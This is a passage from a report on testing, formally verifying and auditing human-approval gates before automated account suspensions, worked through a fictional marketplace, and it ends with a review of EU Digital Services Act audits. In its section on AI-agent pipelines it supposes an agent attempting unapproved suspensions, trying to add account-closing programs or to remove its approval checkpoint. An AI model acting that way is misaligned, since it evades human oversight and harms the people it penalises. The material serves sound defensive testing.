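Now suppose that Marlow lets undecided proposals through after 24 hours, as in the earlier example, by means of a timer that writes an approval into the record. In the table, this is a new step from WAITING to APPROVED, and the checker reports no fault. The mistake is in the model, where APPROVED means only that a matching approval exists, while the requirement calls for an authorised person. Once the engineers give approvals written by the timer their own state, TIMED OUT, the checker finds a shorter failing run:

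WAITING → TIMED OUT → SUSPENDED

After the repair, the account service accepts only approvals created through an authorised reviewer's own login, and the timer moves overdue proposals to a supervisor's queue, where they remain in WAITING. In the re-check, no run reaches TIMED OUT, and APPROVED is again the only state that leads to SUSPENDED.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults explains why the pipeline should take no action when no one responds. A mechanism that requires explicit permission tends to refuse when it is faulty, which people soon notice, whereas one that acts unless something forbids it tends to allow the action, which may go unnoticed in normal use. At Marlow, the first fault produces a growing queue, and the second produces suspensions that look like all the others.

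The model covers one case and one suspension, so it can't represent one approval releasing two actions. Checking for that failure would require a larger model, and the number of states grows quickly as engineers add cases, reviewers and timers.

Engineers can also run such checks on plans that software has just written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) turns an AI agent's plan into a set of states and checks it before any step runs. In one of its examples, the plan lacks the approval required before an isolation step, and the failed check goes back to the planner so it can add the approval.

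### Published proofs and what they leave open

The closest published proof concerns AI agents that send messages and use files, not systems that punish people. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built an approval check around a core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs. They prove that every protected call uses up one approval that was issued earlier in the same task, has not been used before, and matches the exact operation and its inputs.

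The proof covers everything that can happen to an approval. Issuing one only adds a new entry. An allowed call moves the matching entry to the set of used approvals before the action starts, and no later step moves it back, so an approval is used up even if the action fails. The rule also rejects an old approval when the agent recomputes an identical summary, because the new copy counts as a different object.

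Bindschaedler and colleagues check a workflow's design to see whether every path to an irreversible action passes through a suitable approval step. Their checker accepted sound synthetic workflows and rejected those in which they had deliberately omitted an approval step, used the wrong type or left a path uncovered. They did not test it on an approval pipeline in use.

Anderson separated the proof that a model is secure from the demonstration that the running system matches it. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues narrow the gap between model and running system by proving properties of the functions that run, but they assume that the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools is correct, and that calls happen one at a time. Another approach is to compare live events with the formula. Schneider and Traytel (2019), in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order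 Temporal Logic*, verified a monitor that does this, so its verdicts are dependable if the event stream is complete.

Routes outside the model are probably the larger risk. Marlow's table omits the clean-up program, so the proof remains valid even when that program suspends the seller without approval. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, tested their approval mechanism in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one success, but they explicitly do not claim that the mechanism is impossible to bypass. Credential confinement makes the problem easier, because Marlow can check which programs hold a key to the account database instead of trying to imagine every route. That check still requires inspection and tests on the running system.

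No proof of this kind can show that the reviewer exercised good judgement. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues state that their monitor checks that an approval exists and is used up, "but not whether the reviewer judged correctly". Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment". A sound design can guarantee that opportunity, but the reviewer may still approve every proposal after two seconds.

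## Testing the software before and after release

Tests can reach routes that the proof left out, such as Marlow's nightly clean-up program, because testers work on the actual system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI* (2025), which covers sensitive but unclassified government information, defines a test as exercising a mechanism "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

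An approval step usually passes a test when nothing happens, so a tester can easily mistake a broken test for a working approval step. A suspension may fail, for example, because the test account does not exist or the network is down. Each test should therefore be paired with one in which the same request succeeds with a valid approval. The tester should also check the account and the money afterwards, because a program can return "refused" and still leave a suspension waiting in another queue.

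### Where the test cases come from

The closest official procedure is for dual authorisation, where two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. It is in SP 800-53A, NIST's manual for assessing security controls. Under the 2014 edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined which actions need dual authorisation and whether the system enforces it for those actions. The assessor examines policies, settings and lists of user privileges, interviews administrators and developers, and tests the mechanism. NIST replaced that edition in 2022, but the 2025 draft keeps both checks. Marlow can use the procedure with one human approver instead of two, because its software makes the proposal.

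The procedure names the mechanism to test but contains no test cases. *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (2026), by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is more specific. A tester records the requests from a normal run, then skips a step, changes the order, reuses an identifier, alters a status value or sends dependent steps at the same time. OWASP warns that workflow faults are specific to each application, so testers have to write the misuse cases by hand from the requirements.

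Each test below breaks exactly one condition of Marlow's approval requirement. If a test broke two, the testers could not tell which check had caused a refusal. They use a copy of the system with invented accounts and send requests straight to the account service, because a button missing from the reviewer's screen does not stop another program from sending the request.

| Test | Set-up | Expected result | Fault it exposes |
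|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Request a suspension while the case is waiting | Refusal, and the account stays open | The service trusts the caller to have asked a reviewer |
| Rejected proposal | A reviewer rejects, then the request arrives | Refusal, and any temporary freeze ends | The service checks that a decision exists, not what it was |
| Expired approval | Approve, then move the test clock past eight hours | Refusal, and the proposal returns to the queue | The screen shows the expiry time but the service ignores it |
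| Another case | Use seller A's approval to suspend seller B | Refusal | The service checks the approval number but not the account |
| New evidence | Approve, then add a message from the seller | Refusal and a new review | The service does not compare versions |
| Changed penalty | Approve 30 days, then request a permanent ban on the same version | Refusal | The approval covers the case but not the exact action |
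| Used approval | Suspend, reinstate on appeal, then send the approval again | Refusal, and the account stays open | One approval works twice |
| No authority | A trainee approves, or someone who left the team last month | Refusal | Any staff login counts, or the list of reviewers is out of date |
| Approval by the proposer | An employee files a case by hand and approves it | Refusal until a colleague approves | One person can do both jobs |

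The new-evidence test uses the message that might have saved the camera seller. OWASP's guide describes the same fault on a bulletin board that checks a post for banned words on submission but not after an edit, so a user can post something harmless and then change it. In another of its examples, a shop credits loyalty points before the customer pays and must take them back if the customer cancels. Marlow's automatic freeze on payments must likewise end when a reviewer rejects the suspension.

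### Failures, privileged routes and settings

The next tests concern the conditions around the approval.

| Test | Set-up | Expected result | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk approval | Approve 200 proposals at once, three of which changed after the page loaded | Separate records for 197, and a new review for three | The reviewer approves a list, not cases |
| Retry | Cut the connection after the suspension but before the reply | One suspension and one notice | The sender repeats the action because it saw no answer |
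| Simultaneous requests | Send two copies at the same instant | Exactly one succeeds | The check and the use of the approval are separate steps |
| Review queue down | Stop the queue for longer than every timer in the system | No actions, an alarm, and all proposals still waiting after restart | Silence counts as consent |
| Approval records unreachable | Make the database return errors, blanks or nothing | No actions | The service treats an error as a yes |
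| Administrator's console | Close an account from the console | The same approval check applies | Privileged screens skip the check |
| Import | Load a file in which 20 of 500 accounts have the status "suspended" | The 20 go to the review queue | The import writes the status directly |
| Emergency route | Trigger it for one seller | A temporary block with a named person, an end time and a review | The exception has become an ordinary route |
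| Threshold | One employee lowers 0.90 to 0.60 | The change waits for a second person | One employee can freeze thousands of accounts |
| Approval setting | One employee switches off "approval required" | The change waits, and the gate stays on | A single setting removes the gate |

Duplicate requests do the most damage when they arrive late. If the message queue redelivers a suspension request three days after the original, when the seller has already won her appeal, an account service that checks only whether the account is open will suspend her again. A service that marks approvals as used will reject the duplicate.

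The outage test can miss faults if it is too short. Marlow's old timer released undecided proposals after 24 hours, so a one-hour outage would not have triggered it. Testers should read every time limit in the configuration and move the clock past the longest. They should also watch the restart, when a program clearing the backlog may treat hundreds of waiting proposals as overdue.

The right test result for bulk approval depends partly on policy, since an organisation may forbid it altogether. An older edition of OWASP's verification standard, reproduced in OWASP's *Business Logic Security*, requires applications to process steps in "realistic human time". Such a limit would stop a script that uses a reviewer's login to approve 200 cases in four seconds, but not a reviewer who approves one case every ten seconds without reading any of them.

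Emergency routes are legitimate in some systems. Under NIST's control text, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organisations should consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A case about undelivered phones does not seem to meet that description, and a temporary stop on new listings would protect buyers while the case is pending.

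Settings need tests because changing one can be an enforcement action. Marlow freezes payments automatically above the threshold, so an employee who lowers it to 0.60 freezes the money of every seller between 0.60 and 0.90 without touching a case. A US security requirement for intrusion-detection systems, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The IDPS must enforce dual authorization based on organizational policies and procedures* (2012), calls for software to enforce a second approval because an administrator could otherwise change the configuration without a colleague's oversight. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists dual authorisation for system changes separately from dual authorisation for commands, and Marlow likewise needs a separate test for each.

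### Listing every route to an action

All these tests cover only routes that someone has thought of. To find the others, engineers can work backwards from a list of every change that would hurt a seller, such as a closed account, withheld money, removed listings or a drop to the last page of search results. For each change, they find where the system stores it, and then who and what can alter it.

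The list of access rights shows every person, program and key that can write to the account database, but not when or why they do so. A search of the code shows each place that calls the suspension function or writes the account status directly, but it misses commands typed by a database administrator and programs that belong to another company. The 2022 edition of NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI* suggests that assessors examine both documents and a "system generated list" of dual-authorisation credentials or rules. The generated list is more useful because it includes rights missing from the documents.

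At Marlow the search might produce this inventory:

| Route | Where the engineers find it | What they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly clean-up program | Its login can write to the account database | Remove that right, and let the program file proposals only |
| Administrator's console | It calls the suspension function | Send its requests through the approval check |
| Partner import | The code writes the status column | Reject files that set the status |
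| Restored backup | A database administrator mentions it in an interview | Reapply later decisions before the site reopens |
| Payment provider's own block | The contract allows the provider to hold money | Ask for its rules and records, and mark the route as untested until they arrive |

The backup is easy to miss because it contains no code that suspends anyone. If Marlow restores Monday's data on Wednesday, a seller whom a reviewer reinstated on Tuesday is suspended again, with a genuine approval from the previous week on file.

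Marlow may be unable to test the payment provider at all. Under NIST's procedure, an assessor who cannot obtain enough information records the result as "other than satisfied", the same label as for a possible fault. This is a sensible rule for any approval test, because people tend to treat a missing result as a pass by the time the report reaches management.

Engineers can check the inventory against the logins that changed any account's status in the past year. A login that isn't in the inventory suggests that the inventory is missing a route. They should repeat the check whenever someone adds a program, a supplier or a key.

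### Removing the check on purpose

A test suite may pass because the software works or because the tests miss its faults. Mutation testing helps to distinguish these cases. An engineer deliberately introduces a small fault into a copy of the code, called a mutant, and runs the suite on it. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the fault. If every test passes, the suite would miss the same fault if someone introduced it by accident.

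The obvious mutant for an approval step is a version of the software with the approval check removed. Marlow's engineers delete the check and run the 19 tests. If the suite still passes, the testers most likely replaced the account service with a stand-in that always returns "refused". Programmers often use stand-ins to make tests faster, but this one replaces the component that contains the check.

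Smaller mutants reveal more about the tests. The engineers can delete only the version comparison, extend the expiry from eight hours to eighty, leave approvals unmarked after use, or make the service continue when the database returns an error. The testers might have merged the new-evidence and changed-penalty tests into one, in which a new complaint also raises the penalty to a ban. Without the version comparison, the service would still refuse because the penalty no longer matches the approved one. The suite would therefore pass, even though a seller's message that left the penalty unchanged would no longer stop her suspension.

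A mutant can also survive because another check enforces the same rule. For example, if the database rejects any suspension without an approval number, deleting the check in the account service may change nothing. The engineers have to disable each check in turn, and then both together, to learn whether the tests cover either. They need to do this on a copy of the system with no connection to live accounts, because the software will suspend people without approval during the test.

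Mutation testing measures a suite against the faults that someone chose to insert. This becomes a problem when one language model writes the code, the tests and the mutants. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models with the same training data or ancestry may overlook the same flaws, and proposes a ratio to measure this:

ρ = (share of cases where the builder makes a flaw and the tester misses it) ÷ (builder's flaw rate × tester's miss rate on independently planted flaws)

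If ρ is 1, a model's code and its tests fail independently. Suppose the model writes a faulty approval check in 4% of attempts, and its tests miss 10% of the faults that outside engineers plant. If the failures were independent, 0.4% of attempts would produce a fault that the tests miss. If the actual figure is 1.2%, ρ is 3, and the tests miss 30% of the model's own faults. Testing with mutants from the same model might not reveal this, because they may be the kind of fault its tests already catch.

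As Ghanem says, the idea that models building, defending and attacking software all fail together is still a hypothesis, although researchers have measured correlated errors between pairs of models. Using a separate vendor's model may not make the test independent, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Machine testers can still be very good. In the final of a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown real flaws, with no human help. For a rule as simple as "no approval, no suspension", though, a fixed test that an engineer has read takes little effort, and its result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

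### Shadow runs and synthetic accounts

Test data are tidier than live data. In a shadow run, Marlow feeds a copy of each live case to the new version of its software while the old version still makes the real decisions. The new version records what it would have done. After two weeks, the engineers look for any suspension that the new version would have carried out without a matching approval.

Shadow runs expose faults triggered by inputs that invented cases rarely include, such as messages in an unexpected order or accounts from a company that Marlow bought years ago. The new version will also propose suspensions that the old one did not. No reviewer has seen these, so the software should hold them. If the engineers copy the old version's approvals across to keep the run moving, the run no longer tests whether the software waits for approval.

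A shadow version that holds a live key could act on real accounts, so its login should have no right to change them. A shadow run therefore does not test the final step, from the account service to the real database.

Synthetic accounts can cover that step. Marlow creates 40 sellers in the live system, gives them histories that score above 0.90, and makes sure that no reviewer approves action against them. If any of them is suspended, that proves there is a path that bypasses review, and an alarm should reach an engineer within minutes. A designated tester should reject the proposals against some of these accounts, and the proposals against others should stay undecided, because a faulty program might treat the two differently. The accounts should also vary in country, age and payment method so that different programs pick them up.

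Programmers who know about synthetic accounts tend to exclude them from their programs. If the clean-up program skips every account with "test" in its name, the 40 synthetic accounts will stay open while real sellers lose theirs. Marlow should therefore keep the list of synthetic accounts from the teams that write these programs. To confirm that the alarm works, it also needs an occasional synthetic account with a valid approval, which the service must suspend. Real buyers must not be able to order from any synthetic account.

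If none of 40 accounts above the threshold is suspended, that is good evidence against a bypass that affects every such account, but weak evidence against a rare one. A fault that suspends 2% of such accounts at random has about a 55% chance of affecting at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

### Pipelines run by AI agents

If Marlow's detection software is an AI agent, a language model that calls other programs, it may act differently each time it processes the same complaint. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes the possible actions as a probability distribution with a long tail that can include unsafe use of tools. Like the designs described earlier, the paper's design enforces approval outside the model. Luo and Leon-Garcia demonstrate some of its mechanisms in a prototype.

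The test catalogue needs no change because its requests go straight to the approval check, which returns the same result for the same request each time. An instruction in the agent's prompt to wait for approval cannot block an unapproved action, however many times the agent has obeyed it.

The whole pipeline still needs many runs, mainly to find routes that the engineers missed. Testers should count attempts separately from completed actions. Suppose that in 2,000 runs on varied complaints, the agent requests a suspension without approval 14 times and the service refuses every time. The gate has held, but without it those 14 suspensions would have gone through. A tester who stopped at 20 runs would have had about an 87% chance (0.993²⁰) of seeing no attempts, and might have concluded that the prompt was enough to prevent them.

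If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 runs, that limit is 0.15%, or one or two unapproved suspensions among Marlow's 1,000 proposals a week. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' 100 trials of simultaneous requests exclude only failure rates above about 3% per trial. The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 2,000 runs on one complaint are weak evidence of how the software would handle a complaint that contains hidden instructions.

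Luo and Leon-Garcia also allow for agents that change the application while it runs, for instance by altering its components and how they connect. An inventory of routes may therefore become outdated while the application is running. Testers should include runs in which the agent tries to add a program that can close accounts, or to remove the checkpoint. The layer outside the agent should block both attempts. Testers should repeat the runs after any change to the model or prompt, even if the approval check is unchanged.

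### Tests that follow the current rules

Every test compares the software with a requirement, and the requirement may be wrong. Under a US government check for network devices, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013), assessors verify dual authorisation where the organisation's policy requires it. If no policy requires it, the absence of dual authorisation is not a finding. Marlow could therefore pass with a policy that covers only permanent suspensions, while its payment freezes run with no human involved.

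Testers should derive the expected results from the law or policy, not from the programmers' specification. Australia's automated welfare debt system calculated debts by a method the law did not permit, yet it could have passed tests against its own specification. Ghanem notes more generally that no check of the code can reveal an error in the specification, and gives people authority over the specification.

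Each test can include a note of the provision it is based on, the provision's date and who interpreted it. When the rule changes, Marlow can find the tests that depend on it, rewrite them and run the suite again before the change takes effect. Without these notes, the old tests keep passing after the rule changes. NIST treats "operating as intended" and "producing the desired outcome" as separate questions about a control, and the answers can differ as soon as the law changes.

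New rules can require new tests. For example, California's act on automated dismissals bans the use of output that the reviewer finds incomplete, so the software needs a test in which the reviewer marks the output as incomplete and then presses "approve", and the system must refuse. A test suite written in 2026 would probably not include this test, because most designers would have treated the button press as the decision and the reviewer's comment as a note.

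Cases that straddle the date a law takes effect also need a test. For example, a manager might approve a dismissal under the old procedure on 30 June 2027, with the payroll system due to carry it out on 1 July, when the Californian act takes effect. The tester sets the clock to each date in turn. If the approval record includes the policy version, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, the system can return the case to the manager on 1 July. Without it, the old approval will still look valid.

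## Auditing the records of approvals

Tests on synthetic accounts can miss a fault that affects only real sellers. Once Marlow's pipeline has been running for a while, an auditor can use its records to check what happened to those sellers, either by reconciliation, which checks every action against the approval records, or by sampling, which examines a subset in more depth. A program can do the matching, so reconciliation suits simple questions, such as whether an approval existed before the suspension. Auditors use sampling when a person must read the case file to answer the question, or when they cannot get the full logs.

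### Matching every action

The auditor has to start from the actions, because if she starts from the approval records, she will miss any suspension that has no record. At Marlow, she takes every account that changed to "suspended" during one week and, for each one, looks for an approval that meets every condition of Marlow's approval requirement, from the case version to the eight-hour limit.

Suppose the account database contains 962 suspensions for the week and the approval log contains 950 approvals. The match might produce this result:

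| Result of the match | Suspensions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid approval | 938 | The approval step worked |
| No approval record | 15 | The nightly clean-up program suspended the sellers |
| Approval for an earlier version of the case | 4 | The account service did not compare versions |
| Approval later than the suspension | 3 | Someone added the approval afterwards, or the clocks disagree |
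| Approval already used | 2 | A program repeated the request |

In total, 24 suspensions lack a valid approval. An auditor who compared only the total numbers of suspensions and approvals would find a difference of 12, because seven of these suspensions have outdated or late approvals on record, and five approvals never led to a suspension. In another week, the totals could match while the clean-up program was still suspending people.

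Before she starts matching, the auditor must decide which actions needed an approval. This can be difficult. For example, the US tax rule on supervisors' written approval exempts penalties that a computer calculates automatically, so an unsigned penalty may be lawful or unlawful depending on how the agency arrived at it. An auditor who accepts the agency's own "automatic" label can't find mislabeled penalties. Even with a perfect reconciliation, she would learn nothing about human review of the penalties that software produces by itself. Marlow could likewise keep its payment freezes out of the match by calling them holding measures.

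### What the match depends on

The list of actions and the list of approvals have to come from different systems. Suppose Marlow's account service writes an entry in both the action log and the approval log whenever it suspends someone. Every suspension would then have a matching approval entry, even if nobody approved it. The approvals should come from the system in which reviewers log in and decide. The actions should come from the database that holds each account's status, because the clean-up program can change that database without going through the account service.

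A simple sum helps to check whether the list of actions is complete. If 4,210 accounts were suspended on Monday morning, and the list contains 962 suspensions and 61 reinstatements for the week, then 5,111 accounts should be suspended the following Monday. If the database contains 5,118, the list is probably missing seven suspensions. Sellers' complaints provide another check, since a complaint about a suspension that is not on the list reveals a gap.

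The two systems' clocks must also agree. Suppose the account service suspends a seller at 10:00, and a reviewer notices the missing approval and adds one at 10:03. If the service's clock runs five minutes fast, the log puts the suspension at 10:05, after the approval, and the case passes the audit. A slow clock makes valid approvals look late. Marlow can set both systems by one time source and treat any gap smaller than the remaining clock error as unresolved. It can also make the service store the approval number when it acts, which is impossible if the approval doesn't exist yet.

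Someone who can edit the approval log can hide problems with past approvals. One protection is to store in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes an old approval, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so Marlow should send the latest hash to an outside party each day. This exposes changes made after the hash is sent, but not entries that were false when written, such as the approvals that Marlow's old timer recorded for overdue proposals.

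The log must contain the facts an auditor needs. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) recommended that YouTube keep evidence of when it decides on a user's notice about illegal content, including the date. Without a recorded date, an auditor can't establish whether the decision came before the action.

### How much a sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of all actions lacks an approval, and the auditor draws *n* actions at random. The chance that every one of them has an approval is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

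```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the same limit that applied to repeated runs of an AI agent, and it gives these results:

| Actions sampled, all with an approval | Upper bound on the share without one | Number in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
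| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true share may well be zero. But an auditor who has checked 300 actions and found them all approved still can't rule out 10,000 unapproved ones in a million. To rule out as few as ten, she would have to check more than 250,000 actions, and it would be easier to match all million to their approval records. Sampling is therefore a poor way to test the gate claim when the full logs are available.

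A random sample can also miss a fault that comes from one source. The clean-up program accounts for 15 of the 962 suspensions in the example, and about 38% of random samples of 60 would contain none of them. If the auditor instead draws a few actions from each login that changed an account's status, her sample will include the program. She must also draw the cases herself, because the calculation is invalid if Marlow's managers choose them.

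The sample has to come from a list of all appeals submitted. If Marlow's software rejects some appeals before they reach the case system, a sample from that system will omit them. The auditor might then find a qualified employee's name on all 300 cases and wrongly conclude that people decide every appeal.

### What a sign-off proves

An approval record shows which reviewer's login approved an action and when, but not who or what used the login. Marlow can compare the approvals with its staff roster. If a login approved 40 suspensions while its owner was on leave, a colleague or a program used it, and the record is false even though every field is complete.

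It is harder to establish whether the reviewer judged the case. Two approval records can look the same even if one reviewer spent twelve minutes on the login history and the other pressed "approve" immediately. A signature is therefore good evidence for the gate claim but very weak evidence for the judgement claim. An organisation that wants better evidence of judgement has to record more, for example which documents the reviewer opened, for how long, and what reason she gave.

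Such details are better at ruling out a careful review than at confirming one. If the reviewer never opened the camera seller's login history, she cannot have considered it, but even if she opened it, she may not have read it. The reasons on file have the same weakness. An identical sentence in 400 files suggests that reviewers paste it in, while a note that mentions the unfamiliar city shows that someone saw the login history, but not that she drew the right conclusion. The Amsterdam judges in the Uber case wanted this more specific kind of evidence.

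These traces also become less useful once reviewers know that auditors count them. Reviewers with a target of opening every document will open them all, whether or not they read them.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are a rare public example of outsiders checking records of approvals. According to the accounting firm KPMG, 23 very large platforms and two search engines need an external audit every year as of 2025. The companies pay for these audits themselves (Google, 2025). The auditors rate compliance with each duty as "Positive", "Positive with comments" or "Negative". Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints, so the auditors have to establish whether people took part in those decisions. A "Positive" on this duty does not mean that anyone approved the action the user complained about.

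Two firms have audited X, formerly Twitter, on this point. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, by FTI Consulting, covers August 2023 to August 2024. FTI relied on written confirmation from X, internal documents and interviews with staff. According to these sources, complaints go to a case-management system, where an agent decides and at least one colleague corroborates the decision. X also discusses overturned cases with its agents in weekly meetings. FTI's conclusion was "Positive", but it did not say how many complaints it examined.

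Parts of FTI's account are hard to reconcile. One line of its summary mentions additional peer review only for overturned cases. If that is correct, a colleague checks an agent's decision only when the agent upholds a complaint, which could discourage reversals. FTI also relied on X's transparency report for details of the agents' competence, yet found elsewhere that X's transparency reporting lacked detail on moderators' qualifications.

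The accounting firm BDO audited the following period, from August 2024 to June 2025. According to BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, the auditors tested compliance with Article 20(6) by first questioning X and then inspecting items from its complaint-handling system. They concluded that an "appropriately qualified staff member" had taken each decision and had not relied solely on automated means. The published version hides what the items were and whom BDO questioned. An appendix on sampling methodology defines inquiry, observation and inspection but gives no sample sizes. BDO had rated the inherent risk of non-compliance with this duty as high.

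EY's audit of YouTube covered August 2023 to May 2024 and described its procedure more fully. The auditors questioned managers, walked through the process, read the internal policy on appeals and checked controls on access to the systems and changes to them. They also sampled appeals and checked each reviewer's team and job title or job description. From these they concluded that qualified staff had supervised the appeals.

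| Audit | Evidence for Article 20(6) | Number of complaints checked | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTI on X, 2023–24 | Written confirmation, documents, staff interviews | Not stated | Positive |
| EY on YouTube, 2023–24 | Interviews, walkthrough, policy, system controls, reviewers' job titles and teams | A sample of unstated size | Positive |
| BDO on X, 2024–25 | Questions to X, unnamed items from the complaint system | Not stated | Positive |

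A job title indicates that the platform assigned the appeal to a suitable person. At Marlow, an appeal that a "senior appeals specialist" closed after three seconds would pass a check of job titles. BDO makes a stronger claim, that a qualified person took each decision, but readers can't assess it without knowing what BDO inspected. None of the three audits describes matching every complaint decision against a record of who made it, although large platforms keep these records digitally and the law gives auditors access to relevant data.

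### What the sample sizes imply

EY publishes its general rules for sampling. When it relies on a platform's internal controls, it checks at least 25 items from a population of more than 250. When it tests outcomes without relying on controls, as it did for Article 20(6), it either enlarges the sample, for example to 60, or adds other procedures. It treats a duty as breached if the control fails for more than 5% of the period or if the actual or projected error exceeds 5%, though a serious enough fault can count as a breach below that level.

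If 60 sampled appeals were all in order, the upper bound would be 4.9%, just low enough to support the 5% threshold. A sample of 25 would be too small. If software alone had decided 5% of all appeals, about 28% of samples of that size would include none of them (0.95²⁵). When EY finds one exception that it considers random, it checks at least 15 more items, for a total of 40. One exception in 40 gives an upper bound of 11.3%, the same as none in 25, so the extra items restore the original level of assurance but don't lower the bound to 5%.

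Auditors can reasonably reply that they do not rely on the sample alone. If YouTube's system cannot close an appeal without a reviewer's login, and nobody has changed that part of the software, a few cases may be enough to confirm that it works as described. Combining a small sample with EY's checks on access and software changes is sound if the auditors tested the login rule specifically, but EY's description refers only to "relevant IT controls".

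The 5% threshold is a separate problem. On a platform that decides a million appeals a year, it would allow up to 50,000 decisions without a qualified person, unless the auditors found the fault serious for another reason. In the same audit, EY applied the threshold to YouTube's reports of confirmed child sexual abuse material, some of which had failed to reach the US clearing house promptly because of transmission errors. EY deemed the error rate immaterial because it was below 5% of confirmed cases, although it recommended more frequent alerts. A percentage threshold that works for a company's accounts can be unsuitable for a duty owed to each individual.

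BDO applied no such threshold to Article 20(6). Read literally, this means a single automated decision would have been a breach. But a strict standard adds little if the sample is small, because the auditors may never see a decision that violates it.

### Criticisms of the audits and limits on the auditors

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel reviewed most of the audit reports that 19 providers published at the end of 2024 and found little sign of ambitious testing. The auditors did not report whether they had tried different interfaces or used dummy accounts, and they seemed not to have run broad empirical tests. By contrast, under an earlier German law on online content, testers sent platforms many notices and observed how they responded.

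An auditor could adapt this method to Article 20(6) by filing 60 complaints through her own accounts and then asking the platform for its records of them. By comparing those records with her own independent log, she could tell if a complaint had never reached the case system, which she could not do from the platform's list alone.

Holznagel also objects that auditors avoid interpreting the law. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the legal text as its criterion and added the company's definitions of terms where they existed. He argues that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the law. In its report on YouTube, EY explains that professional standards prohibit its auditors from developing their own criteria. For Article 20(6), the report does not define "appropriately qualified" or "supervision", which may explain why the auditors turned to job titles.

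A platform's interpretation of the law can also determine which cases an auditor sees. YouTube considered it disproportionately burdensome to handle complaints about comments under Article 20, and EY left comments out of its audit of that article. A sample of the remaining appeals can't show how YouTube treats people whose comments it removes. EY checked the underlying list more closely for another duty, which requires platforms to prioritize notices from officially designated reporters. It examined the database query, including the dates and the reporters' addresses, before accepting that no such notices had arrived. Checking the list of appeals in the same way would make a sample from it more convincing.

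Holznagel rates FTI's audit of X above those of the large accounting firms, because FTI documented shortcomings even where the European Commission was already investigating. That judgement seems fair for the audit as a whole but not for Article 20(6), where FTI reported less testing than EY did. FTI asked for the policies that agents apply to complaints, but X withheld them as legally privileged, so FTI could not confirm that the process was diligent and non-arbitrary. It still concluded "Positive with comments" on that duty. FTI also had no access to the database that would have shown whether users had six months to complain, and it concluded "Positive" on that duty.

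BDO gave X a "Positive with comments" on out-of-court disputes because X had a process in place, although there had been no cases to test. Under NIST's rule on missing evidence, the result would have been "other than satisfied". BDO was more cautious about ten provisions that the Commission was investigating. It reached no conclusion on them and issued a negative opinion overall, so that opinion does not reflect any finding about complaint decisions.

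The law lets platforms remove sensitive information from the published version of these reports, which limits what the public can learn. Regulators may not be limited in the same way, since the Commission presumably receives the full version. The number of complaints examined does not seem sensitive. An outsider could calculate the upper bound from three figures: how many complaint decisions the platform made, how many of them the auditors drew at random, and how many of those drawn involved no qualified person.

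EY also audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Meta (2024) says that over 90% of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance. Because of the Commission's investigations, EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, including the one that requires complaint systems to let users submit precise and well-supported complaints. Holznagel does not list Article 20(6) among the provisions skipped for Facebook or TikTok.

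The Commission has since reached a preliminary finding against Meta on this point. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission considers that users have difficulty explaining why they disagree with a decision or supplying evidence. Meta denies any breach. If the Commission is right, an auditor could confirm from the records that a qualified employee supervised every complaint, while a user whose account was taken over with a stolen password still had no way to tell that employee what had happened.

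## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Marlow's approval records rarely show whether a reviewer would have stopped a wrongful suspension, because nobody has worked out which suspensions were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

The count of mistaken approvals means little without a comparison group. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants approve the camera seller's suspension after seeing her score of 0.94. If 35 of another 100 approve it without seeing the score, the case is hard and the score added little. If only 10 do, the score probably caused most of the mistakes.

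Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer who approves a wrongful action because of the score makes a commission error. People can also show algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to disregard a machine's advice, typically after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than their own judgement. At Marlow, a reviewer with this tendency would let real fraudsters keep trading.

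### Green's case against relying on reviewers

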